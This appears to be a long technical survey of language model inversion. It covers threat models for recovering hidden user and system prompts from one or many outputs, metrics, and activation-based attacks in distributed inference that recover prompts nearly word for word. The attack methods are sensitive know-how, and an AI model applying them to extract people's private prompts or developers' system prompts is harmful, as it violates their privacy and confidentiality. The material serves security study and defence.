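# Recovering hidden prompts from one output or from many: threat models for language model inversion

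## Hidden prompts and what it means to recover one

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a whole document, it returns a reply. People often see the reply without the prompt. A colleague forwards a summary but not the request behind it, or a company's chatbot follows instructions that its customers never see. Language model inversion is the attempt to recover the prompt from the model's output. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) posed the problem under that name in *Language Model Inversion* and tried to solve it using the probabilities that a model computes for its next word. Whether an adversary has only one reply to work from or can ask for more makes a considerable difference.

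### From prompt to reply

The software around the model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model from Meta used in many inversion experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 100,277 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Every layer combines the vector at each position with information from earlier positions and outputs a new set of vectors, and these intermediate vectors are called the model's activations.

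After the last layer, the vector at the final position (the "hidden state") holds what the model needs to predict the next token. Multiplying it by a large matrix gives one score, called a logit, for each item in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / τ)

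where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there were only three candidate tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the top candidate gets a probability of about 67% and the weakest about 9%. At 0.5 the top candidate rises to 87% and the weakest drops below 2%. At 2 the gap narrows, to 51% and 19%. So a low temperature makes replies predictable, and a high one makes them varied.

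The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different pick near the start can change the rest of the reply.

This is the main reason why the same prompt yields different replies. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) give an example in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*. They ran the chat version of Llama 2 three times on a question about which is a nonrenewable resource, solar energy, wind energy or coal. All three replies give coal as the answer and explain what "nonrenewable" means, but in different words. One labels coal as option "(D)", although the prompt had only three options and no letters.

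Setting the temperature to zero should remove the variation, since the software then always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). In practice, replies from hosted models still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to how computers round numbers. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, so the order of additions can slightly change a result. A busy server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. That size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no single user can know or control. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the graphics chips as causes, and describes how a tiny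 rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of reasoning.

### User prompts and system prompts

A user prompt is the request an end user types, and it may contain things the user would not want a stranger to read. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists several examples, including a request to explain a named person's sleep and exercise patterns from fitness-tracker data. The reply to such a request might circulate more widely than the user expected.

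A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before every user's request. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example "You are a helpful financial assistant who responds gracefully and concisely" in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Real ones can be much longer, and may set out which tools the model should use, which topics it must refuse and what tone suits the brand. Developers have commercial and security reasons to keep system prompts private. A good one can take expertise to write, and a competitor who obtains it can copy the product cheaply. A user who knows the exact rules can also get around them more easily.

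Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody should treat prompts as secrets. They say users should keep confidential information out of any prompt whose output will be public, and developers should not rely on a hidden prompt to stop others from cloning an app. Morris and colleagues point out that hidden prompts make it harder for outsiders to scrutinize and regulate AI services. An "adversary" in this literature is therefore anyone who wants to see the prompt, and might be a thief, a journalist or an auditor.

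### Stating the problem

Some notation helps. Let x be the hidden prompt and f the target model, meaning the model that received it. Because of the random sampling, f(x) is not one particular text. It is a probability distribution over possible replies, and

y ~ f(x)

means that y is one reply drawn from that distribution. This covers the case where the whole prompt is hidden, as with another person's user prompt.

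With a system prompt, part of the input is visible, because the person asking wrote it. Call this visible query u. The model receives the system prompt followed by the query, written x ⊕ u, and the reply is

y ~ f(x ⊕ u)

For instance, x might be an instruction to act as a patient math tutor who explains every step, and u might be a question about how to add two fractions. The model's reply depends on both. Someone who sends several queries u₁, u₂ and so on gets a reply to each, and every reply depends on the same x.

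The adversary takes one or more replies and tries to produce a reconstruction, x̂, that is as close to x as possible. One common way is to train an inverse model, a second model that learns from many examples to map replies back to prompts. Ye and colleagues write the inverse model as f⁻¹, although f has no true inverse because different prompts can produce the same reply. Morris and colleagues give the example of the reply "Bogota", from which one might reasonably guess that the prompt asked for the capital of Colombia. But "Name a city in Colombia" could have led to the same reply.

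Inversion is easily confused with two other attacks, but NIST treats all three separately. In model extraction, or model stealing, the attacker wants the model itself, either its weights (the numbers set by training) or facts about its architecture. In training data extraction, the attacker wants text that the model memorized during training. For example, an attacker might type the beginning of a passage about a person and see whether the model completes it with a real email address. The hidden prompt x is an input that the model receives at the time of use, so a developer can change x by rewriting the system prompt without changing the weights or the training data.

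The older term "model inversion" adds to the confusion because the techniques it describes sometimes do expose training data. In a face-recognition system where each category stands for one person, an input rebuilt from the output may look like that person's training photos. But in prompt recovery, what the model learned in training mostly interferes. Morris and colleagues describe their aim as finding the specific prompt and filtering out information from the training data.

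### Scoring a reconstruction

Researchers mostly use five measures of how close x̂ is to x. Three of them compare words and can be calculated by hand.

Exact match is the simplest metric. A reconstruction scores 1 if it is identical to the original prompt and 0 otherwise, and the score over a test set is the percentage of prompts that the attack recovers exactly.

Token F1 counts shared words and ignores their order. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) describes a typical method, which is to lowercase both texts, split them into words and count the words they have in common. Precision, P, is that count divided by the length of the reconstruction, and recall, R, is the same count divided by the length of the original. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

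BLEU comes from research on machine translation, and it does take order into account. It looks at n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, it asks what share of the reconstruction's n-grams also occur in the original; an n-gram that occurs once in the original can match only once. The usual version, which *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) also uses, gives the four lengths equal weight. Writing the four shares as p₁ to p₄, the score is

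BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here B is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the reconstruction is at least as long as the original and shrinks as the reconstruction gets shorter. Without it, a reconstruction could score well by containing only a few words that are likely to appear in the original.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the hidden prompt was "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?" and one reconstruction was "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea?" The two questions have the same answer, but their wording differs, so the exact-match score is 0.

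For token F1, the original has 8 words and the reconstruction has 11. They share 7: "is", "the" (twice), "Japanese", "god", "of" and "sea". The reconstruction's third "the" and second "of" don't count because the original has no more copies of those words to match. Precision is therefore 7/11 and recall is 7/8, which gives an F1 of 0.74.

For BLEU, the share of matching single words is again 7/11. In the reconstruction, 6 of the 10 two-word runs, 4 of the 9 three-word runs and 3 of the 8 four-word runs also match. The product of the four fractions is about 0.064, and its fourth root is 0.50. There is no brevity penalty because the reconstruction is longer than the original.

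A hypothetical reconstruction, "Who is the Greek god of the sea?", gets one word wrong, which makes it a different question with a different answer.

| | "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea?" | "Who is the Greek god of the sea?" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Shared words | 7 of 11 | 7 of 8 |
| Token F1 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Matching runs of two, three and four words | 6 of 10, 4 of 9, 3 of 8 | 5 of 7, 3 of 6, 1 of 5 |
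| BLEU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same question? | Yes | No |

The wrong question scores higher than the right one on token F1 and the same on BLEU. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100, so a BLEU of 0.50 appears as 50. Word overlap gives "Japanese" no more weight than "the", even though the question's meaning depends on "Japanese".

The other two measures are meant to compare meaning. For cosine similarity, an embedding model turns each text into a single vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Because the score depends on the embedding model, it can't be computed by hand and is hard to compare across papers. Zhang and colleagues use one OpenAI embedding model and Ye and colleagues use a later one, and there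 is no reason to expect a given score to mean the same thing in both. Nazir and colleagues leave the measure out because scores in earlier work were so high that it seemed to have reached its ceiling.

The last measure uses another language model as a judge. Zhang and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4o the original and the reconstruction and ask, "Are prompt A and prompt B likely to produce similar outputs?" The score is the percentage of pairs that get a "yes". Of the five measures, this is the closest to what someone copying an app cares about, but the answers are noisy. For a hidden system prompt that told the model to act as a talent coach for job interviews, a wordy reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 85.7 got a "yes", while a shorter one that scored 94.6 got a "no". Zhang and colleagues also let the judge answer "unclear" to reduce false positives, whereas Ye and colleagues allow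 only yes or no.

The most important measure depends on what the adversary wants. Zhang and colleagues prefer cosine similarity because someone cloning an app needs only a prompt that means the same thing. That seems right for system prompts but is much less convincing for private user prompts, where a single detail may cause the harm. Suppose the hidden prompt asks for a report on a named customer's shopping habits. A reconstruction that gets everything right except the name would score well on token F1 and BLEU, and probably on cosine similarity, but would reveal very little about the customer. One that recovers the name but garbles the rest could be a more serious leak, even if it scores badly on all five measures.

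## How the adversary's position defines the two threat models

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, can do and knows. Without one, a score for prompt recovery is hard to interpret, because an attack that needs 64 replies may be useless to someone who has only one. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For prompt recovery, these break down into six parts:

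- The target is the hidden text, such as another person's user prompt or a developer's system prompt.
- The position is the adversary's place in the system. The adversary might be a stranger reading a post, a customer of a chatbot, or the owner of a computer that runs some of the model's layers.
- The observations are whatever reaches that position, which may be text, next-token probabilities or activations.
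- Query access is the ability to send something to the model and get a reply.
- Knowledge of the weights can be complete, partial or absent.
- Training data means the prompts and replies that the adversary can gather to train an inverse model.

Query access varies by service. NIST notes that some services let users adjust the temperature or see probabilities along with the text. It also identifies query access as the capability attackers use to extract prompts. That fits an attacker who chats with a customer-service bot, but not someone who finds a single reply in a forwarded email. The second person may be able to use the same model, but can't query it with the hidden prompt in place.

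### The final client and the web-service user

Ye and colleagues pair each type of hidden prompt with one adversary position. The adversary who targets user prompts takes part in distributed inference, in which several computers, called clients, run one model together. Each client holds a few consecutive layers, computes them and passes the activations to the next client. The adversary runs the final client. Someone else's prompt enters at the first client, and the adversary sees a single reply to it.

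Their system-prompt adversary is a user of a web service, who sends queries and collects the replies.

Ye and colleagues represent both cases as a set of N replies, Y = {y₁, …, y_N}. N is 1 for the final client and larger for the web-service user, who may get each reply from a different query. Their experiment on system prompts uses eight queries with one reply each, so N is 8.

The final client could have more information than this, because activations computed from the prompt also pass through it. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, assume an adversary that receives these activations for every other participant's query. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025), a malicious participant records the activations while doing its share of the computation as usual. Ye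 and colleagues don't use the activations and invert only the text.

The number of replies tends to depend on the type of prompt because system prompts are reused. A service sends its system prompt with every request, perhaps thousands of times a day, while most people send a particular request only once. This pattern reflects typical use, and there are exceptions in both directions.

### Who could get 64 replies to another person's prompt?

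Zhang and colleagues start from a similar pair of scenarios. In one, the adversary reads outputs that other users of a service have published and wants to recover the prompts that produced them. In the other, the adversary uses the service directly and wants to recover its system prompt.

The adversary gets only text, without probabilities. Any queries it sends must look like those of ordinary users, so they come from the service's list of supported questions or from the model's own suggestions. The adversary must also do the inversion with a model it controls, since somebody else's model might refuse to help or change without notice.

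In their experiment on user prompts, however, Zhang and colleagues collected 64 replies from the target model for each hidden prompt, which a reader of published outputs would rarely have. They set the temperature to 1.5 so that the replies would differ, then passed all of them to the inverse model. A reader controls neither the number of replies nor the temperature, and both affect the result. With the temperature at 1, the BLEU score fell from 56.9 to 45.0.

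The person who wrote the prompt and the company that runs the model could both obtain 64 replies, but they can already read the prompt. An outsider would need a user who publishes dozens of replies to the same prompt, or a way to run the prompt without seeing it. An app that stores people's requests and lets strangers rerun them would allow this, but such an app would be unusual. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what 64 replies reveal, but much weaker evidence of what someone could learn from a typical post.

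The system-prompt experiment matches its scenario better, partly because it counts "64 outputs" differently. Zhang and colleagues sent four queries, each asking for 16 numbered items, such as short sentences in which the model describes itself, and counted each item as one output. An ordinary chatbot user could collect all four replies in a few minutes.

Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, object that an adversary rarely has 64 outputs in practice, and their own method uses five. But they still define the task as recovering a prompt from the replies to repeated submissions of it. An adversary is more likely to have five replies than 64, but even a second reply to a stranger's private request is hard to get.

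### Two kinds of query

Li and Klabjan's method also shows that "query access" covers two different powers. A language model proposes five candidate prompts. The method runs each one through the target model, compares the new replies with the observed ones, and revises the candidates over several rounds. Each query contains a guess, x′, that the adversary already has, so the new replies come from f(x′), which anyone with access to the same model can sample.

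Getting another reply from f(x) or f(x ⊕ u) is a separate capability, because the adversary must be able to run the model on the hidden prompt again. Any customer of a web service with a system prompt can do this, but an adversary usually can't rerun someone else's finished request.

This ability to ask again separates the settings better than the type of prompt does. An adversary who has it can collect replies until more no longer help. The adversary may also be able to choose the questions, which matters when parts of the prompt apply only in certain situations. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that makes the model act as a historical analyst until the user types "CHANGE", and as a futuristic technologist after that. Sending the same history question a thousand times would reveal nothing about the second role. An adversary who can type freely might trigger it, but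 would have to find the keyword.

An adversary's ability to query the model repeatedly also changes what the defender can do. Queries pass through the service's computers, so the operator can count them, limit them or refuse suspicious ones. Someone who inverts a reply found on a website can do so without contacting the service, which leaves the operator no queries to limit or refuse.

### Hard cases

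The simplest case is a public post that shows one reply but not the user prompt behind it. The reader can't run the hidden prompt again, so this is the one-output setting, even though no distributed system is involved. The reader is in a weaker position than Ye and colleagues' final client because the post may not name the model, and the person who posted the reply may have cut or edited it. If the post does name the model, the reader can test guesses on it but still has only one reply to the real prompt.

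On a prompt marketplace, an adversary may target a developer's prompt without being able to collect many replies. Marketplaces such as PromptBase sell prompts, some for as much as $20, and show examples of what each can do. *PRSA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives its marketplace adversary a single example, a visible input and the output it produced. In the notation used for system prompts, the adversary sees u and one y ~ f(x ⊕ u), and wants x. The hidden prompt is reusable, much like a system prompt, but the adversary can't try it on new inputs on the site. If the site shows one example, this is the one-output setting. Several examples make it the multi-output setting, although the seller has chosen the inputs and the adversary can't add more.

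Yang and colleagues contrast the marketplace listing with apps that offer a few free queries, such as those in OpenAI's GPT Store. There the adversary can query the app more than once but doesn't know which version of the model is answering, whereas the marketplace listing names the version. An adversary can therefore know more about the model without being able to query the hidden prompt, and vice versa.

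A user who presses "regenerate" ten times and publishes every version creates the opposite exception, a user prompt with many replies. All ten are draws from the same f(x), so this is the multi-output setting and the closest real match for Zhang and colleagues' user-prompt experiment, although the reader can't ask for an eleventh. An account that runs one fixed hidden prompt every morning and posts the result would be similar, except that its readers could get more replies by waiting. The multi-output setting therefore includes adversaries who choose their queries and others who only collect what somebody else has released.

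Next, consider a system prompt behind a button. Suppose a shopping site has a button labelled "Suggest a gift", which always sends the same query u, and no text box. A visitor can press it repeatedly and collect replies

y₁, y₂, …, y_N ~ f(x ⊕ u)

This is the multi-output setting without any choice of query. Zhang and colleagues note that users can't ask adversarial questions on services that allow only pre-defined queries, and they count it as an advantage that their approach doesn't need such questions. But a visitor to this site couldn't send their four queries either, because the button never asks the model to describe itself. Their results may overstate what the visitor would learn. If the site stores the first reply and shows it to everyone, pressing the button again reveals nothing new, and the visitor is back in the one-output setting. If the button works on a document that the visitor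 supplies, u can vary.

A long conversation can belong to both settings at once. Suppose someone sends three prompts in a row and publishes only the replies. The model receives the whole conversation so far each time, so

y₁ ~ f(x₁)

y₂ ~ f(x₁ ⊕ y₁ ⊕ x₂)

y₃ ~ f(x₁ ⊕ y₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ y₂ ⊕ x₃)

The number of outputs available to an adversary should be counted separately for each piece of hidden text, including only the observed replies that depend on it. Consider an adversary who sees the three replies in a conversation but not the prompts x₁, x₂ and x₃. All three replies depend on x₁, so the adversary is in the multi-output setting for that prompt, but only the last reply depends on x₃, which puts the adversary in the one-output setting for it. Even for x₁, the three replies are less informative than three resampled replies to x₁ would be, because the second reply mainly answers x₂. If the service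 also has a system prompt, it influences every reply.

### Does the adversary know the weights?

Ye and colleagues assume white-box access in both settings, meaning the adversary has the target model's weights. NIST uses the term more strictly, for full knowledge of a system including its training data, and would call an attacker with only the weights "gray-box". Someone with the weights can run the model on any prompt they can write down, as often as they like and at any temperature, but not on the hidden prompt x, which they don't know. Whether they can get more outputs from x is therefore a separate assumption.

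For distributed inference, Ye and colleagues argue that open models predominate because running a proprietary model would reveal its weights to every participating client. The argument is sound for models whose weights are already public, since the final client stores only its own layers but can download the rest. It is less exact for a proprietary model, because each client in the arrangement they describe needs only its own share of the layers. One malicious client would learn part of the model, and several would have to collude to assemble all of it. An owner might refuse that risk, which would support their conclusion, but an owner who trusted the participants might accept it. The final client would then know the last few layers but not the first ones.

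Privately modified models raise a related problem. Ye and colleagues report in their appendix that they fine-tuned the target model (trained it further, changing its weights) on each dataset, using 50,000 examples, so that it would follow the prompts better. Their attack reuses the target model to write the reconstruction, so copying that setup would seem to require the fine-tuned weights, not just the public Llama 2 weights. A group that runs its own fine-tuned model across several computers might never publish its weights in full.

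The paper's argument for web services is that some companies release the weights of models they also offer online, so an adversary could collect replies from the website and study the weights separately. The paper gives Qwen and DeepSeek as examples, and its appendix adds Mistral, Falcon and DBRX.

This works only if the website runs the same model as the download, and companies that host other developers' models do not always run the released version. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared replies from 31 commercial services for four Llama models with replies from the weights Meta released, and found that 11 of the services produced a different distribution of replies. A host may, for instance, have quantized the model (stored its weights with less precision to save money) or fine-tuned it without telling users.

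*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes similar variety in data from late 2025. Hosts of a model with the same name can differ in the exact version, the quantization, the length of text they accept and the safety software around the model. In the paper's sample, 23 providers each offered DeepSeek-V3.1, and customers kept using older Qwen models after newer ones had come out. An adversary who sees only "DeepSeek" or "Qwen" on a website may therefore not know which weights to download. Neither study focuses on the developers' own websites, where a match is more likely, though even there a company could serve an unreleased version.

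An adversary could try to check whether a service runs the same model as a known one. Gao and colleagues' test needs only about ten samples per prompt on average, but it compares replies to prompts that the tester knows. A hidden system prompt would make the service's replies differ from those of the bare model even if the weights were identical. The check is therefore practical on an API that adds no hidden text, and much harder on a finished app.

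The white-box assumption fails for closed services, and Ye and colleagues list their dependence on it as a limitation. Their system-prompt test used prompts based on descriptions of real GPT Store apps, which run on OpenAI's closed models, but Llama 2 generated the replies.

Some of their other results suggest that exact weights help the attack but aren't essential, and that a small mismatch reduces its performance only slightly. An attack trained on the original Llama 2 reached a BLEU score of 36.09 on a publicly available quantized version, only about one point above Zhang and colleagues' method, which doesn't use the weights. When they replaced the copy of the target model inside the attack with Qwen2, a different public model, BLEU fell from 35.20 to 33.38.

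In the one-output setting, *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trains an inverse model using only text from the target model, then recovers each prompt from a single reply. Recovering the exact sequence of tokens also requires the target's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, but the paper reports that recovering just the meaning does not.

### Replies to observe and replies to train on

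An attack that recovers a hidden prompt from one reply may still need many replies to known prompts beforehand, to train the inverse model on how the target model responds. Suhail and colleagues start the target model from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary and generate 256 tokens each time. This produces about 38 million tokens for one pass of training, or about an hour of work on one high-end GPU. They list the number of responses their attack requires as "Just One", which is correct for the hidden prompt but excludes the responses used for training.

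The same distinction explains why Ye and colleagues can draw four replies to each user prompt in their training set without breaking their own one-reply rule. The adversary knows those prompts and can resample them freely. Their 15,000 training prompts yield 60,000 replies per dataset. For system prompts, eight queries to each of 15,000 prompts yield 120,000. Zhang and colleagues trained their user-prompt model on 64 short replies to each of 30,000 prompts, or 1.92 million in total. They also gave it 64 replies to each hidden prompt during the attack. Only resampling the hidden prompts conflicts with the scenario of a reader who finds published outputs.

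An adversary who has the weights can generate training replies cheaply and in private. Without the weights, the adversary must buy the replies from a service, which could notice the traffic or forbid it. Suhail and colleagues avoided this problem by training against open models that they treated as black boxes.

The adversary also needs training prompts that resemble the hidden ones. Ye and colleagues drew their training and test prompts from the same datasets, in effect assuming that the adversary knows roughly what kind of prompts the victim writes. Recovery can be much worse without this knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues tested an inverse model on prompts from ShareGPT, a website where people share their ChatGPT conversations, after training on a different collection of instructions, BLEU fell from 56.9 to 2.5. Cosine similarity fell less, from 96.7 to 84.2. Suhail and colleagues got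 a BLEU of 63 on ShareGPT prompts after fine-tuning on other ShareGPT prompts, and 26 after fine-tuning on a different collection. A final client that knows nothing about the other participants may get results closer to the lower figures.

### Positions compared

The table lists the main positions and what each allows. "Ask again" means running the model on the hidden prompt again. It doesn't cover sending other prompts, which most of these adversaries can do with some copy of the model. One row is for a customer who receives probabilities as well as text, the kind of information Nazir and colleagues use.

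| Position | What the adversary observes | Can it ask again? | Does it know the weights? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of a post with one reply | One text, possibly edited | No | Only if it can identify the model and the weights are public | One-output |
| Visitor to a prompt marketplace | One or a few outputs, with their inputs | No | Only if the version named in the listing is public | One-output, or multi-output with a fixed number of replies |
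| Reader of every regenerated version | Several replies to one user prompt | No | Only if it can identify the model and the weights are public | Multi-output with a fixed number of replies |
| Final client in distributed inference | One reply, plus the activations it receives | No | Usually, because most such systems run open models | One-output |
| Client in the middle of the chain | Activations | No | Usually, for the same reason | Neither, unless it also sees the reply |
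| Visitor with a fixed button | Replies to one unchanging query | Yes, but only with that query | Only if the site runs a public model that the visitor can identify | Multi-output, if the replies vary |
| User of a web service with a text box | Replies to queries of its choice | Yes, within the service's limits | Only if the service runs released weights | Multi-output |
| Customer who also receives probabilities | Replies and next-token probabilities | Yes, within the service's limits | Only if the service runs released weights | Multi-output, with more information per reply |

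## What the last machine in a distributed pipeline sees

Ye and colleagues' final client inverts only the text of one reply, although activations also pass through it. Several attacks can recover the prompt from activations almost word for word, so it is questionable to assume that an adversary in this position would use only the text.

People split large language models across computers because the models don't fit on ordinary hardware. OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, needs more than 350 GB of graphics memory, according to Qu, Zhou and colleagues' *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*. Six people with 24 GB graphics cards can run the smaller Llama-65B together, and Petals, a system from Hugging Face and Yandex Research, lets strangers pool their cards over the internet.

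### One request, four machines

Take Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and represents each token as a vector of 8,192 numbers. Suppose four machines hold 20 layers each, and a user sends a prompt of 100 tokens. In the layout that Qu and colleagues assume, the request travels like this:

1. Machine 1 belongs to the user. It splits the prompt into tokens, looks up a starting vector for each one in a table called the embedding layer, and runs layers 1 to 20. The text of the prompt never leaves this machine.
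2. Machine 2 receives 100 vectors, one per token. It runs layers 21 to 40 and sends 100 new vectors to Machine 3.
3. Machine 3 runs layers 41 to 60 and passes on another 100 vectors.
4. Machine 4 runs layers 61 to 80. It then applies the final layer, the matrix that produces the logits, and picks the next token.

The new token goes back to Machine 1, and the cycle repeats. Inference software normally stores its results for earlier positions, so each further token requires sending only one vector over each link.

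Machine 4 receives 819,200 numbers for the prompt alone and sends back a single token. It needs all of them because attention, the step in which a layer combines information across positions, also happens in layers 61 to 80 and requires a vector for every earlier token. By contrast, a machine that holds only the final layer needs just the vector at the last position.

In some systems, the last machine doesn't pick the token. Luo, Yu and Xiao's *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* describes Petals as having a client module on the user's side, which holds the tokenizer, the embedding layer and a few of the model's layers, and server modules, which hold the layers in between. Vectors travel between the client and the servers in both directions. This fits a design in which the last server returns vectors to the user's machine, which picks the token.

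In that design, the last server never receives the reply as text. Its owner could still recover the reply, because each chosen token enters the next round as a new vector, and the attacks on prompt tokens also apply to reply tokens. But the server receives activations rather than the reply, so a threat model in which the adversary has only the reply describes it poorly.

### The objection to a text-only final client

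Laid out as an argument, the objection has four steps:

1. The last machine must receive a vector for every position in the prompt, unless it holds only the final layer.
2. The model's weights are usually public, so the machine's owner can run the earlier layers on any guess and compare the result with what arrived.
3. The vectors reveal far more about the prompt than one sampled reply does.
4. An attack that uses only the reply therefore understates what the owner can learn.

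The first step follows from how attention works, and Ye and colleagues accept the second because they assume an adversary with the weights. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about the third step.

In the four-machine layout, Machine 4 picks every token of the reply using only the vectors it receives, its own layers and some random numbers. Those vectors must therefore contain at least as much information about the prompt as the reply does. An attacker may still be unable to extract that information in practice, and for some time doing so looked hard.

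### Working backwards through 60 layers

The attacker receives vectors A and wants a sequence of tokens x for which F(E(x)) = A, where E is the embedding layer and F is all the layers between the embedding layer and the attacker's machine. The attacker can't feasibly try every possible prompt, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10²²⁵ different prompts of 50 tokens.

Qu and colleagues split the problem into two stages. In the first, the attacker ignores tokens and treats the starting vectors as unknown numbers. The attack begins with random values v. It then runs v through F, measures how far the result is from A, and adjusts v to shrink the distance, repeating these steps 2,000 times.

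Left at that, the method tends to go wrong. Many sets of starting vectors lead to activations close to A, and most of them aren't near the vectors of any real tokens. The attack therefore adds a penalty and looks for the v that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖F(v) − A‖² + λ Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − E(t)‖²

The first term measures the mismatch with the observed activations. The second is a penalty that adds up, over every position i, the squared distance from vᵢ to the nearest starting vector of any vocabulary token t. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. This is the paper's "constrained optimization", which keeps the search close to inputs that could be text.

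The second stage turns v into tokens. The obvious way is to take the nearest token at each position, but that recovered only 54.9% of them. Instead, the attack moves through the prompt from left to right and checks candidates against the observed activations. At position j it chooses the token t that minimizes

‖F(E(x̂₁, …, x̂ⱼ₋₁, t))ⱼ − Aⱼ‖²

where x̂₁ to x̂ⱼ₋₁ are the tokens it has already settled on, and the subscript j outside the brackets picks out the vector at that position.

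This greedy method works because of causal attention. In models that generate text, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. Suppose a prompt begins "My daughter has asthma". The first vector depends only on "My", so the attacker can identify that token without knowing the rest. The second vector then depends on only one unknown token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, recovering a 50-token prompt takes at most 50 × 32,000, or 1.6 million, tries. In a model such as BERT, each vector also depends on later tokens, so the attacker couldn't isolate one unknown at a time.

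Running a 65-billion-parameter model 32,000 times per token was still too slow for Qu and colleagues, so they tried at most 20 candidates at each position. Ten are the tokens nearest to vⱼ from the first stage. The other ten are the most likely continuations according to a smaller model, Llama-7B, which helps with punctuation and words like "of" that are easy to confuse with others.

They tested the attack on 150 airline reviews, with Llama-65B split across four machines and the attacker controlling the last one. Working back through 60 of the model's 80 layers, the attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in their correct positions. The best earlier method, adapted from work on sentence embeddings, recovered 22.8%, and Morris and colleagues' method for next-token probabilities recovered 14.8%. This comparison somewhat favors the new attack, because the earlier methods had to be adapted to the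 task. Comparing versions of the new attack is more informative. Accuracy was 38.5% with neither the penalty nor the matching step, 65.1% with matching alone, and 88.4% with both.

Being last in line cost the attacker little. The second machine recovered 92.0% of the tokens and the third 90.5%.

Token accuracy overstates how well the attack recovers details that matter for privacy. The attack recovered only 66% of names and other key terms in full, because a name often consists of several tokens and one wrong token makes the whole name wrong. In one published example, the attack recovered a long review nearly word for word after a garbled opening, but it got wrong two details that would help identify the passenger, changing flight "JP650" to "pp250" and 28 August to 8 August.

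Qu and colleagues also tested their attack on privately modified models, which had posed a problem for Ye and colleagues' white-box assumption. They used three models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The attacker knew the public base model and the weights added to its own layers, but not those added on other machines. It recovered between 85% and 90% of the tokens by alternating between estimating the prompt and estimating the missing weights. Keeping this kind of fine-tuning secret offers little protection, although a model with all its weights retrained might be harder to attack.

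### Trying every token

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) drops the first stage and relies on matching alone. To save time, the attack uses a language model to rank the vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next, then tries tokens in that order until one fits. The average search tries about 100 tokens, and recovering a 50-token prompt typically takes two minutes.

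The vectors rarely match exactly, because the attacker's computer rounds numbers slightly differently from the victim's. The attack accepts a token when its vector is within a set distance of the observed one. If no token is close enough, it takes the nearest one.

They tested the attack on 1,000 passages of web text, cut to 50 tokens, with two smaller open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt counted as decoded only if every token was right, a stricter measure than token accuracy. The attack decoded 100% of the prompts from Gemma at each of six depths. For Llama, it decoded 100% up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. The few failures mostly involved odd formatting or accidental repetitions, such as "the price price was high", where a wrong token came early in the ranking and the attack accepted it.

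The gap between 88.4% of tokens and nearly 100% of whole prompts probably comes from the candidate lists. Qu and colleagues' attack misses any token that isn't among its 20 candidates, while this attack can try the whole vocabulary. Its tests were also easier, because each try takes far less compute on a model with 2 or 8 billion parameters than on one with 65 billion, and the prompts were short, although a few trials with more than 200 tokens worked about as well.

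The same group's *Hidden No More* (2025) also reports nearly perfect recovery. It proposes a scheme called Cascade, which divides the prompt's token positions among several parties. A participant would then no longer receive a vector for every token, so the first step of the objection would no longer hold.

### Do different prompts ever give the same vectors?

Matching would fail if two tokens produced the same vector at the same position, since the attacker couldn't tell them apart. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. Let r(s; θ) be the vector at the last position when a model with weights θ processes the prompt s. Their theorem says that, with probability one,

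s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The map from prompts to final vectors is one-to-one, so two prompts that both lead to the reply "Bogota" still produce different final vectors.

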